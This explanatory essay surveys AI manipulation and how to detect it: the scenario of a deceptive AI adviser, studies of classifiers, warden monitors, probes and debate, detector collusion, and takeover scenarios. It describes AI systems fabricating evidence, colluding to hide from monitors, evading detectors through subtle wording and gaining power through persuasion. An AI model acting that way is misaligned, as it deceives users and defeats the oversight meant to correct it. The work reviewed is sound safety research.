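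None of these experiments asked people directly whether something other than good reasons had changed their minds. The answers would be hard to score, because researchers would first have to establish what did change each person's mind. Researchers could give some people an argument with an irrelevant emotional appeal and others the same argument without it. The difference between the groups would show the appeal's average effect, which researchers could compare with how much people thought it had affected them.

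### The politician and the trusted adviser

In all these experiments, people met an AI that they had no particular reason to trust. The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a busy politician who has good reason to trust hers. In this scenario, AI does every job that can be done remotely better than people do, and the politician's AI has become her most capable adviser. She once ignored its doubts about an infrastructure bill. Her state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and her approval rating collapsed.

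The AI now falsely tells her that a human adviser who has worked for her for years is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, her chief of staff remarks that the man has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes a report, fabricated by the AI, with compelling graphs that appear to show his advice on foreign policy has been consistently poor. Emails from constituents, some of them written by the AI, demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for the evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

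The claim surprises the politician, but the AI has surprised her many times before and been right, so she has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the others. According to the post, someone in her position would not even try to spot the lie.

A person might not catch her AI in a lie because checking its claims takes so long. Suppose, for illustration, that it tells her 1,000 surprising things a year, one of them is a lie, and each takes three hours to check. Checking everything would take 3,000 hours, which is more than most people work in a year. Checking 50 claims at random would take 150 hours and give her a 5% chance of catching the lie. A rival who trusted his AI would have spent those 150 hours on something else. According to the post, people who distrust their AI are likely to lose out to people who don't.

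She could defend herself by checking the claims that matter most to her decisions, rather than checking at random or waiting until something looks suspicious. If only ten of the thousand claims would lead her to dismiss someone, she could check all ten in 30 hours, and the lie would be among them.

However, she would have to check against something the AI doesn't control. Suppose she hears the accusation from six sources, each of which would double the odds that it is true. If the six are independent, they multiply the odds by 64. If all six trace back to the AI, they still look independent to her, but they justify at most one doubling, and none if she knows that the AI is lying.

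The post claims that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a loyal adviser. This claim is more modest than the post's title suggests, and doesn't extend to persuading people that one plus one is three. It also assumes that the AI is determined to deceive, perhaps because a foreign state tampered with its training, and that nobody has taken precautions.

### Whether someone would expose the lie

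According to the post, government adoption of AI is well under way, contrary to the objection that governments will adopt it too slowly for it to have the chance to deceive them. In January 2026, for example, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Using a model to summarise documents is still a long way from letting it judge staff loyalty, but the first could lead to the second if the summaries keep proving useful.

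A better objection is that the injured party will speak up, since the adviser knows he is loyal and has every reason to say so. According to the post, however, the AI may decide which messages reach the politician and may summarise his complaint uncharitably. If he goes to her office, she will hear his one argument after many for the other side. People also often keep false beliefs when others try to correct them, according to the post, which cites tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe.

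The tobacco executives are a poor example because they earned their living from cigarettes and may not have believed what they said, whereas the politician gains nothing from a false belief about her adviser and loses a good adviser if she acts on it. But the post could have made the stronger reply that a disloyal adviser would deny the charge just as firmly as a loyal one, so she learns almost nothing from his denial. He needs evidence to clear himself, such as a record of where he was when he was supposedly absent. If he has it and she is willing to look at it, she has a fair chance of learning the truth.

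Rival AIs might also expose the lie, and she might trust one of them as much as the liar. The post says this could help, but only if the second AI wants to expose the first and is in a position to do so. AIs with different goals might still collude, and an AI that manages her diary may never see the accusation. If two AIs did argue in front of her, she might work out which was right. She might also lose faith in both, favour one for no good reason, or dismiss the whole thing as the sort of mistake AIs sometimes make.

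People can discover that an AI's claim was false without realising that it lied, because an exposed lie looks like an honest error and people forgive errors in an adviser that is nearly always right. An AI that lies often should eventually have a lie exposed. If each lie has a 5% chance of exposure, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 is exposed is about 92%. To recognise deceit, however, someone would have to collect the errors and notice that they favoured the same side. A single politician who sees only a few of them would struggle to do that.

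The argument that people who trust AI will win also overlooks the harm that an AI's lies can do to them. A politician who keeps dismissing loyal staff because an AI lied about them will not prosper for long. For her to keep winning, the AI would have to lie rarely, or only about things that do her little harm, but it could still mislead her at the one moment that mattered to it.

Velez and colleagues came closest to testing this with a chatbot that had a hidden agenda, and the chatbot had little effect. But it had not given its users years of correct answers about things that mattered to them, and it did not control what else they read.

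### What manipulation feels like from the inside

People who accept a good argument usually feel that they have seen how things are, not that someone is influencing them. A successful misleading argument can produce the same feeling, because someone who sensed that it was misleading would probably not accept it. The politician who believes the lie about her adviser would feel as she did when the AI was right about the infrastructure bill.

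People can often tell when someone is making them feel guilty, rushing them or wearing them down, and that discomfort is a reason to be suspicious. But the absence of discomfort is much weaker evidence of honesty. In Sabour and colleagues' study, the assistant without a list of tactics did as much harm as the one with a list, but far fewer of the shoppers who used it mentioned a hidden motive.

Time sometimes helps people notice manipulation, as it did for SoundLogic after the AI-box game. But manipulation can also cause a change of mind, and someone who reconsiders while talking to the same AI is still exposed to its influence.

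Armstrong's question was whether the AI could have made the opposite conclusion seem just as convincing. People can't answer this by looking inward either, because each person has had only one of the two conversations. The politician could get a partial answer by having an aide ask a fresh copy of the AI to argue that the adviser is loyal, without mentioning her doubts. If that argument seemed just as strong, she would have reason to distrust her conviction. If it seemed weak, she still wouldn't know whether the adviser was guilty or the AI had held back.

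## Using AI to detect manipulation by AI

An aide who asks a fresh copy of the politician's AI to argue the other side is using one AI to check another. Researchers have proposed more systematic versions. A detector could inspect single messages, whole conversations, or the persuading AI's internal activity, or it could test how well the AI's argument holds up against an opponent.

### Teaching a classifier what manipulation looks like

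A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Training one to recognise manipulation requires examples that people have labelled, and people often disagree about the labels. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 17 students label dialogues from film scripts, with three students reading each one. The students decided whether the dialogue contained manipulation, which of 11 techniques the manipulator used, and which of five weaknesses in the victim the manipulator targeted. Their agreement on whether a dialogue contained manipulation was 0.596, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues had expected about this much agreement because judging manipulation is so subjective.

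People agree much more about narrow categories. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), two raters checked only companion chatbots' replies to users who said goodbye, looking for a few specific tactics, such as telling users that they were leaving too soon or would miss out on something. Their agreement was at least 0.91 for every app. Five of the six apps used such tactics, in 37.4% of replies on average. A detector for these tactics could probably be quite reliable, but it would miss a companion that kept people talking in some other way.

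Even correctly labelling a conversation as manipulative may be of little help in judging whether the manipulation worked. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers scored the conversations using the instructions from several existing detectors. Nearly all the scores barely correlated with how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models did better when asked to predict the change in belief directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their predictions were still off by an average of about 15 points out of 100.

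Shen and colleagues point out that these detectors may still be good at recognising manipulative techniques. El-Sayed and colleagues' idea of process harm gives a reason to flag a guilt trip even when it fails. But a company that used such scores to find the conversations that had influenced people most would often pick the wrong ones.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in simulated conversations. GPT-4o played the user and also scored 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies. Two of the most common strategies, "tactical deception" and "strategic sandbagging", were not associated with weaker user resistance. Emotional blackmail was much rarer but had the strongest association with weaker resistance.

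### Whether AI-written persuasion is harder to detect

Most labelled examples of manipulation were written by people, so a detector might miss manipulation written by an AI. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested this for persuasion in general, which includes honest argument. The researchers took persuasive texts written by people from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and Reddit's r/changemyview, and had four language models produce new versions in four ways. The resulting collection, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts in six languages. Four models were then tested on telling persuasive texts from unpersuasive ones.

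They report F1 scores, which combine the share of persuasive texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A perfect detector scores 1. These are the results in English:

| Persuasive text | GPT-4.1 Mini's score on news | Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on news | Average change from human text, all detectors and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.76 | |
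| Paraphrased by AI | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.7% lower |
| Rewritten by AI to persuade more strongly | 0.81 | 0.80 | 5.3% higher |
| Written freely by AI from a one-sentence summary | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9.8% higher |
| Rewritten by AI to persuade more subtly | 0.40 | 0.65 | 20.4% lower |

AI-written persuasion was easier to detect than human persuasion when the AI wrote freely or tried to persuade more strongly, and about equally hard when it only paraphrased. It was much harder to detect when the researchers asked the AI to be subtle. The same pattern appeared in the other five languages. The researchers asked for subtlety in a single sentence of the prompt, so anyone who wanted to avoid a detector could do the same.

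The subtle versions may also have been less persuasive. Annotators nearly always agreed that a sample of the AI's texts was persuasive and followed the instructions, but nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' minds. If subtlety weakens a message, a persuader has to choose between persuasiveness and concealment, which would help detection.

The scores are also less impressive than they look, because half the texts in each test were persuasive and a program that called every text persuasive would score 0.67. The four detectors did no better than that on the Reddit texts written by people, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67.

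### Rare manipulation and false alarms

Outside such tests, manipulative messages may be much rarer than half. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of innocent messages. Out of 100,000 messages:

1. 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 90 of them.
2. 99,900 are innocent, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.
3. Of the 5,085 alarms, 90 are right, which is 1.8%.

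The same detector does much better where manipulation is common:

| Share of messages that are manipulative | Correct alarms per 100,000 messages | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 37.4%, as in the companions' replies to goodbyes | 33,660 | 3,130 | 91% |

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used GPT-4 to search a large collection of film dialogues for manipulation. They checked 1,378 dialogues it had flagged and judged that 914 were not manipulative.

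Checking the alarms with a second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 250 of the false ones, so 24% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A third such detector would raise this to 85%. But two language models may well misread the same innocent message for the same reason.

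A detector that is nearly useless for judging a single message can still be good at identifying a manipulative chatbot when it is run on many of the chatbot's messages. A detector that flags 5% of honest messages and 90% of manipulative ones would flag about 50 of every 1,000 messages from an honest chatbot, and about 135 from a chatbot that manipulated people in a tenth of its messages. Nobody would know which flags were correct, but the difference between the chatbots would be obvious. The method works badly for a chatbot that rarely manipulates people. If 1 in 1,000 of its messages were manipulative, the detector would flag 5.085% of them all instead of 5%, and an investigator would need hundreds of thousands of messages to see the difference.

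### A second model that watches the chat

A message that looks innocent on its own may be part of a sustained attempt to pressure the user, so a detector that follows the whole conversation has more evidence to use. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads a user's chat with another model as it happens and can send the user private advice. The warden has no access to the other model's private reasoning and can't block its messages, and the user may ignore the warden's advice.

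The researchers recruited 120 people to make decisions with the help of an AI:

- Which of two candidates to hire
- Which of three funds to invest in
- Whether to present a bold business plan or a safe one
- How much access to give a coding assistant to their files

Each person faced all four decisions. In two, the AI was honest, and in the other two it was an adversary that secretly pushed for a bad choice, such as the fund that paid it a high fee. Only some participants had a warden. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

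The adversary succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped least with hiring, where the adversary's success rate fell by 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In the other three cases, the rate fell by 38 to 45 points. For example, when the adversary kept pushing a high-fee fund, the warden told the user to stick to their own calculations, which were correct.

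The warden also warned people about honest advisers. It sometimes misclassified an honest AI's discussion of a job candidate's weaknesses as steering. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. Some of these cases did little harm, because users who refused access to a folder often offered the specific files instead.

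Whether a warden helps also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is with an adversary. In 100,000 conversations, a warden with these results would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 8,600 good ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the warden would do more good than harm only if more than about one conversation in five were with an adversary. The 8.6-point figure comes from an exploratory analysis and is uncertain, and some bad decisions, such as giving a stranger access to all your files, are worse than being too careful. Still, the results suggest using a warden only when the stakes are high or the other side has an obvious motive to manipulate, such as a seller using a chatbot.

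To find out how capable a warden has to be, Wachowiak and colleagues ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a weak language model played the user and a strong one from the same family played the adversary:

| Warden | How often the adversary succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As strong as the adversary | 10.8% |

A weak warden therefore gave most of the protection that a strong one did. One likely reason is that the warden had the easier job. Its instructions specified what to look for, and nobody was trying to persuade it. It could often recognise pressure or an excessive request without knowing which choice was best. In another simulation, the adversary succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its warnings than when it could send only a fixed one.

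These simulations probably overstate the benefit, because simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did. The adversary's standard instructions also didn't mention a warden, so nothing prompted it to hide its tactics from one. The Persuaficial results suggest that an adversary told to be subtle would be harder to detect, and a strong warden might then have a larger advantage over a weak one.

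### Reading the model's internal activity

A warden sees only what the persuader writes. Developers can also look at what happens inside a model, because every word it produces depends on a huge set of intermediate numbers, called activations, that the developer can record. A common method is to train a "probe":

1. Collect examples in which the model answers honestly and others in which it lies.
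2. Record its activations in both cases.
3. Find a simple formula that tells the two sets of activations apart.
4. Apply the formula to new conversations and raise an alarm when the activations resemble those from the lies.

Probes of a model's internal representations might detect manipulation even when its words seem innocent, because the model may still have to represent that a claim is false or that it aims to make the user believe it. By 2026, researchers had built probes that could often tell honest answers from dishonest ones in controlled tests, especially when the model had been told to lie. It is much less certain that such probes would recognise a model that deceives people for aims of its own. Researchers have few confirmed examples of this to train on, so they often use models trained to have a hidden aim as substitutes, but a probe that works on these models may have learned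 something peculiar to them.

Manipulation is harder to detect than lying because it doesn't require false statements. A chatbot that mentions only the favourable studies says nothing false, so a probe for lies might miss it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. If its activations were consistent with that reasoning, there may have been no deceptive aim to detect. A probe might instead look for signs that the model is tracking how persuadable the user is, but such signs wouldn't be enough to show manipulation, since a good teacher also tracks what a pupil is ready to accept.

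Probes also raise false alarms, and using them requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of a seller's chatbot don't have. If developers penalise a model during training when a probe flags it, the model might become more honest, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer detects its dishonesty.

### Debate before a weaker judge

All these methods look for signs of manipulation. Another approach is to give the persuader an opponent that gains by exposing its manipulation. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AIs argue before a human judge who knows less than either. The judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information, and the developer uses the verdicts to train both. If honest arguments win more often, training should make the AIs more honest, and users can then ask them questions without holding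 a debate each time.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, and says it is a blade of grass. But then there should also be green above or below it, so the liar needs another lie to explain why there isn't. The liar's whole story has to match the photograph, so the opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. Each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is enough to settle the point they end up disagreeing about.

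The same idea lets a judge settle questions that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks her how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. Her answers must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

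Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, this kind of argument lets a judge who can make only quick checks decide a far larger class of problems than checking answers alone would. They also tried a simple version on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw only six pixels of each image identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two AIs competed over which pixels to show it.

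The paper acknowledges that the judge is the weak point, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and a debater could exploit this. It also cites Yudkowsky's AI-box games as a reason to think that a capable AI might talk a human into something dangerous, but says a single short sentence would probably not be enough.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

In the example of the primes, Bob can always find the false half because he can count the primes himself. Beth Barnes, who later wrote the report on AI persuasion, described in 2020 what happens when he can't. Suppose Alice says an enormous number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says none of them contains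 a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but not which. If he picks one at random, she will probably be right about it and win.

A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that neither side can find the mistake, even though both know there is one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early debate experiments that Barnes described. A persuader could do something similar with a 300-page report whose conclusion is wrong because of one assumption somewhere in the middle.

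*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a repair in which Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the mistake. Alice has to say which of his estimates is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong that estimate was.

Suppose exactly one of the ten parts of Alice's argument is false, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Together, his estimates imply that the whole argument fails, because all ten parts must be true for it to hold. Alice can challenge one of his estimates, but the part she picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten in the same way, his next error is about 1 point. She gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues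 prove that Bob can do well against any dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has, provided each step has only a few parts.

A drawback of the method is that some honest arguments also lose. If Alice's argument is correct but depends on many uncertain steps all holding, Bob can defeat it by raising a slight doubt about each. The method therefore accepts only arguments that withstand small doubts. A claim that most studies support a drug passes if two thirds of them do, because a few flawed studies wouldn't change the majority, but a long proof in which every line matters might fail. The first version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which undermined its main theorem. The revised version of July 2026 corrects the error.

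### Debates with real judges

The theory assumes that judges assess each small step correctly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, one true and one false. The researchers chose the judges so that about half began with the wrong general belief.

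| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People advised by one AI, which might be arguing for either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people who read a debate and voted, with votes weighted | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people but a single adviser did not. Still, 57.6% accuracy is modest, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time. More than four in ten people chose the false answer even after an AI as capable as its opponent defended the true one.

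Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Discussion among AI judges of the same kind could also make their judgments worse, because a minority with the right answer gave way to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. In panels that mixed different kinds of judges, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often.

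Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. In their version, one AI solves a programming or logic problem and another criticises the solution before a weaker AI judge. This helped in three of five pairings of models, and only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just noting them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible because a critic with no more knowledge than the judge has little to add.

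These experiments tested whether judges could find a correct answer, which is easier to score than whether someone has manipulated them. Training debaters to win could also make them better at exploiting judges. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 research in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Who checks the detector

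A detector also persuades the people who listen to it, so it can mislead them. The warden changed many people's decisions within a few minutes, and they rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5. When it was wrong, it talked some of them out of good choices. A company that wanted to steer its customers could supply a warden that objected only to competitors' products. A customer could ask a third AI to watch the warden, but would then have to trust that AI too.

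One way to stop the regress is to use a detector too simple to have plans of its own. The success of weak wardens is encouraging for this reason, but a simple detector is also easier to fool. A stronger one would catch more, but if it were misaligned it might deliberately not report an AI that it recognised as having the same aims. This collusion would be hard to notice, because the detector would also report nothing if it had found nothing. Testing it on planted examples of manipulation would help, unless it could tell them from real ones.

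Debate has the same problem, because it assumes that at least one of the two AIs will argue for the truth. Rewarding only the winner is meant to ensure this, but the debaters are often copies of the same model, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment. If both had the goal of convincing the judge of something false, they might find a way to cooperate despite the reward.

Debaters could also mislead the judge about something else even when the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments and may choose among them for reasons of its own. For example, an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is safe might pick only evidence that flatters one construction company. Using a mathematical model of debate, they show that small biases needn't reduce a debater's chance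 of winning, and that what these biases convey can add up over many rounds. They propose having the opponent look for a consistent slant across several rounds, which leaves less room for bias but doesn't eliminate it.

For some questions, a checker doesn't need a trusted AI. Suppose an AI reads a million patient reports and says that most of them favour a drug, when only 45% do. To support its claim, it must misdescribe at least 5% of the reports. A person who reads 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of these, provided that the AI can't change its descriptions once it knows which reports the person will read. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) enforce this by saving the AI's state and restoring it before each question, so that earlier questions can't affect its answer. In their test, a checker needed about 76 such spot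 checks for a calculation that involved up to 67 million items.

The method works only when a few wrong answers wouldn't change the result, and it fails if the AI can store information somewhere the checker doesn't reset. The checker also has to control the computer the AI runs on, which users of a company's chatbot don't. Nobody has shown how to take a question such as whether an AI companion is turning someone against their friends and break it into parts that a person could check one at a time.

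## How manipulation by AI could lead to catastrophe

If detectors miss some manipulation, the harm depends on who is manipulating whom, and why. An assistant that steers shoppers to the wrong fitness tracker costs them some money. People who fear a catastrophe also think that a misaligned AI, or people in control of one, would use persuasion to gain power, and that the damage would be vast and hard to undo.

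Linch set out a short version of the case in December 2026:

1. AI's ability to manipulate and influence people is already well within the human range.
2. It could go far beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and likeliest ways for AI to take over.
4. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover. People might hold false beliefs just when they have to make decisions about superhuman AI, or become stuck with preferences that better reflection would have changed.
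5. People should therefore do much more to counter it.

Experiments support the first step, and the dispute over whether persuasion has a ceiling is about the second. The third and fourth steps require an explanation of how conversation could lead to lasting control.

### Winning over a few powerful people

An AI that can't yet run factories or armies needs people to act for it, but perhaps only a few. One LessWrong writer argues that slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough, because an AI could choose ambitious people and help them take over a country. People have taken over countries without AI, and twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build almost anything, including, in Stalin's case, the atomic bomb. An AI that controlled a dictator could use that power to build the machines it needed to operate without people.

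One skeptic thinks there is something like an efficient market for power, in which so many people already compete that no easy advantages are left. The skeptic also expects societies to adapt, because people, unlike a computer that a hacker can take over in a minute, notice when something strange is happening and push back.

The writer replied that some people have overcome this resistance. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. Lenin and Hitler also wrote about their plans long before carrying them out, which suggests that they didn't rise by luck alone. This last point is weak because it leaves out the many would-be dictators who also wrote down their plans but failed.

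The writer accepts that most candidates fail, and suggests that an AI could back many and put more effort into those who made progress. If each of 100 candidates had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But if journalists or rivals also had a 5% chance of exposing each candidate as an AI's puppet, the chance that all 100 escaped exposure would be under 1%, and a single exposure might put everyone on guard. The plan works only if nobody can tell an AI's puppet from a politician who uses an AI adviser, as most politicians may do by then.

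The heads of AI companies might be easier targets. The writer thinks they got where they are partly because they expect AI to turn out well, and that, like anyone, they tend to think well of something they helped to make. An AI might only have to convince one of them that it was safe, rather than make them a dictator, and a leader who already relied on it as a trusted adviser would have good reasons to believe it. Fewer people have to agree to a company's decision than to a change of government, so there would be less resistance. But a chief executive who suddenly relaxed the safety rules would still have to explain this to engineers and directors.

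Another forum participant imagined a likeable but not very intelligent AI that gets several talented people attached to it. These people might win over a politician for it or discredit its opponents. But the participant noted that the engineers and security experts it would need seem unusually resistant to falling for chatbots.

In one scenario, a persuasive AI that still needs humans to keep it running convinces everyone that researchers have solved alignment, speeds up work on robots that could replace people, and takes over only when the robots are ready. Its persuasion has to last only until then.

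The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a model that tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, without having been instructed to deceive people. The maintainer refused. The incident gives some support to the premise that an AI would use whatever persuasive ability it had, but not to the claim that this ability is great.

### Helping someone seize power

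An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still help them take over. Alex Kastner wrote a scenario in which the chief executive of an AI company becomes, in effect, dictator of the world with the help of an obedient superintelligence. His team's guesses at the chance of a chief executive doing this, assuming AI itself doesn't take over, ranged from 2% to 20%.

In an early draft, the chief executive staged a military coup. Kastner replaced it with a gradual rise through politics, in which the chief executive takes credit for the AI's apparent benefits, some of them illusory. He reasoned that an AI able to defeat an army with robots would probably have a gentler method. That is plausible, but it makes the scenario weaker evidence about persuasion, because an AI that could win by force doesn't depend on being persuasive. Kastner also tentatively suggested that the AI might need only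 the political skill of the best humans if it knew what everyone involved wanted and knew.

Persuasion could matter more to someone without an army of robots. Linch's example of generals who each think the others support a coup shows how a false expectation can make itself true. Suppose each of ten generals would join a coup only if at least six of the others did:

- If each thinks the others are loyal, all ten stay loyal.
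- If an AI privately convinces each one that the other nine have agreed, all ten join, and what it told them becomes true.

None of the generals has to change his mind about whether the coup is a good idea.

Rivals would have AI too, and theirs could warn the generals. One forum participant expected that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and it would be spread more evenly. Another replied that power might go to whoever owned the most expensive machinery. Much depends on how equal the AIs are, since a company could keep its best model for itself and sell its rivals a weaker one.

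Even if the government had an equally good AI, that might not save it. Suppose a general hears from one source that nine colleagues have agreed to turn against the government, and from another that none has. He must guess which is right, and may think it dangerous to be the last loyal man. He would be much safer if he could ask the nine in person.

### Ideologies that stop fading

Beth Barnes's main scenario in *Risks from AI persuasion* could happen without anyone planning it. People generally want others to share their ideology, and the ideologies that most emphasize winning converts tend to grow. Three things limit this growth: people pass beliefs on imperfectly, chance plays a part, and beliefs that fit the facts have some advantage. Barnes argues that highly persuasive AI would weaken all three limits.

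Small changes in how well people pass on a belief compound over generations. Suppose 70% of believers' children keep the belief in each generation, and nobody converts. Only 24% of the first believers' great-great-grandchildren would share it. If an AI tutor raised the rate to 98%, 92% would.

Fear could speed this up, because parents who think somebody else's AI might convert their child have a reason to allow only material that agrees with their own views. Barnes thinks that in an extreme case this could lead to stable authoritarianism, or to groups so isolated that they can hardly cooperate. Such groups would also find it hard to correct their mistakes, because they would have excluded the people most likely to point them out.

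Barnes herself gives reasons for doubt. She thinks most past alarms about a decline in public reasoning were wrong, and that social media probably hasn't increased polarisation. People profess many strange beliefs to show that they belong to a group, without acting on them. In the scenario she considered most typical, AI tutors in authoritarian states are only slightly better at indoctrination than the teachers they replace.

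In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Barnes had focused on exotic possibilities and neglected more mundane ones. He imagined AI cutting the cost of censorship to a hundredth and doubling the effect of propaganda by 2026, without any new kind of technology. If an hour a week of partisan media had moved people two percentile points along the political spectrum in 2020, the same hour would move them four in 2026. He wanted researchers to track both the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda over time.

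Censorship may matter more than persuasion. The weak results for AI persuasion outside the laboratory come mostly from countries where people can hear opposing views, so they are little evidence of how well it would work for a state that also uses AI to censor those views.

### Corrupting people's values by helping them

In all these cases, a person or an AI wants to change people's minds. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai asks how to prevent even "aligned" AIs from corrupting human values unintentionally. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them fail. For example, a program that recognises animals reliably might label a slightly altered photograph of a cat as a toaster. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults.

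Suppose someone asks a helpful AI whether it would be right to replace humanity with happier digital minds. Human moral instincts did not develop to handle that question. The AI offers an argument, the person finds it convincing and asks for more, and after a month they hold a view that would once have horrified them. They may have learned something, or the AI may have found arguments that exploit a flaw in their moral judgment.

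Dai thinks this problem is worst in philosophy. In a reply to Barnes, he pointed out that people can say whether a philosophical argument persuaded them as easily as they can in any other subject, but they have little idea what makes a philosophical explanation correct. A developer who trains a model on people's ratings can check its mathematics against known answers, but not its ethics. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he suggests that defending against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how to do it correctly. He thinks this may take several decades, and doubts that there will be time without a long pause in AI development. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its skill at coding and science.

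In a reply headed *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, one critic objects that the same change in values can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. A slave owner in 1700 might have said that abolitionists had corrupted his children. Comparing people with how they would have turned out without AI doesn't help much in identifying corruption, because the longer they live with AI, the harder it is to work out what they would otherwise have valued. Another critic suspects that Dai mistakes indecision for uncertainty. If several incompatible ways of reasoning about morality are all acceptable, there may be no right answer for an AI to lead people away from.

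These objections make it hard to say which values would be corrupt, but people can still object to how they acquired their values. Someone who thinks two moral outlooks are equally acceptable may not want a chatbot's choice of examples to determine which one they adopt.

Another objection is that the danger comes from reflection, and that gut feeling protects people from it. On this view, someone whose theory implies that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age should trust their horror over the theory. That seems right about the example, but it is also a reason to worry more about an AI that is good at arguing people out of their horror.

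Barnes wrote at the top of her report that it focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI that can plan. She thought the bigger risk might come if developers solved alignment in a narrow sense while people still lacked the philosophical competence to stop persuasive AI from distorting how they reflect. Such damage would be hard to undo, because people would judge the change in their values by their new values.

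### Users drawn into delusions

The LessWrong writer who thinks slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough also thinks existing AI has shown how easy people are to control. The writer points to users who have wrecked their lives after long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases in which such conversations left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. Journalists have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

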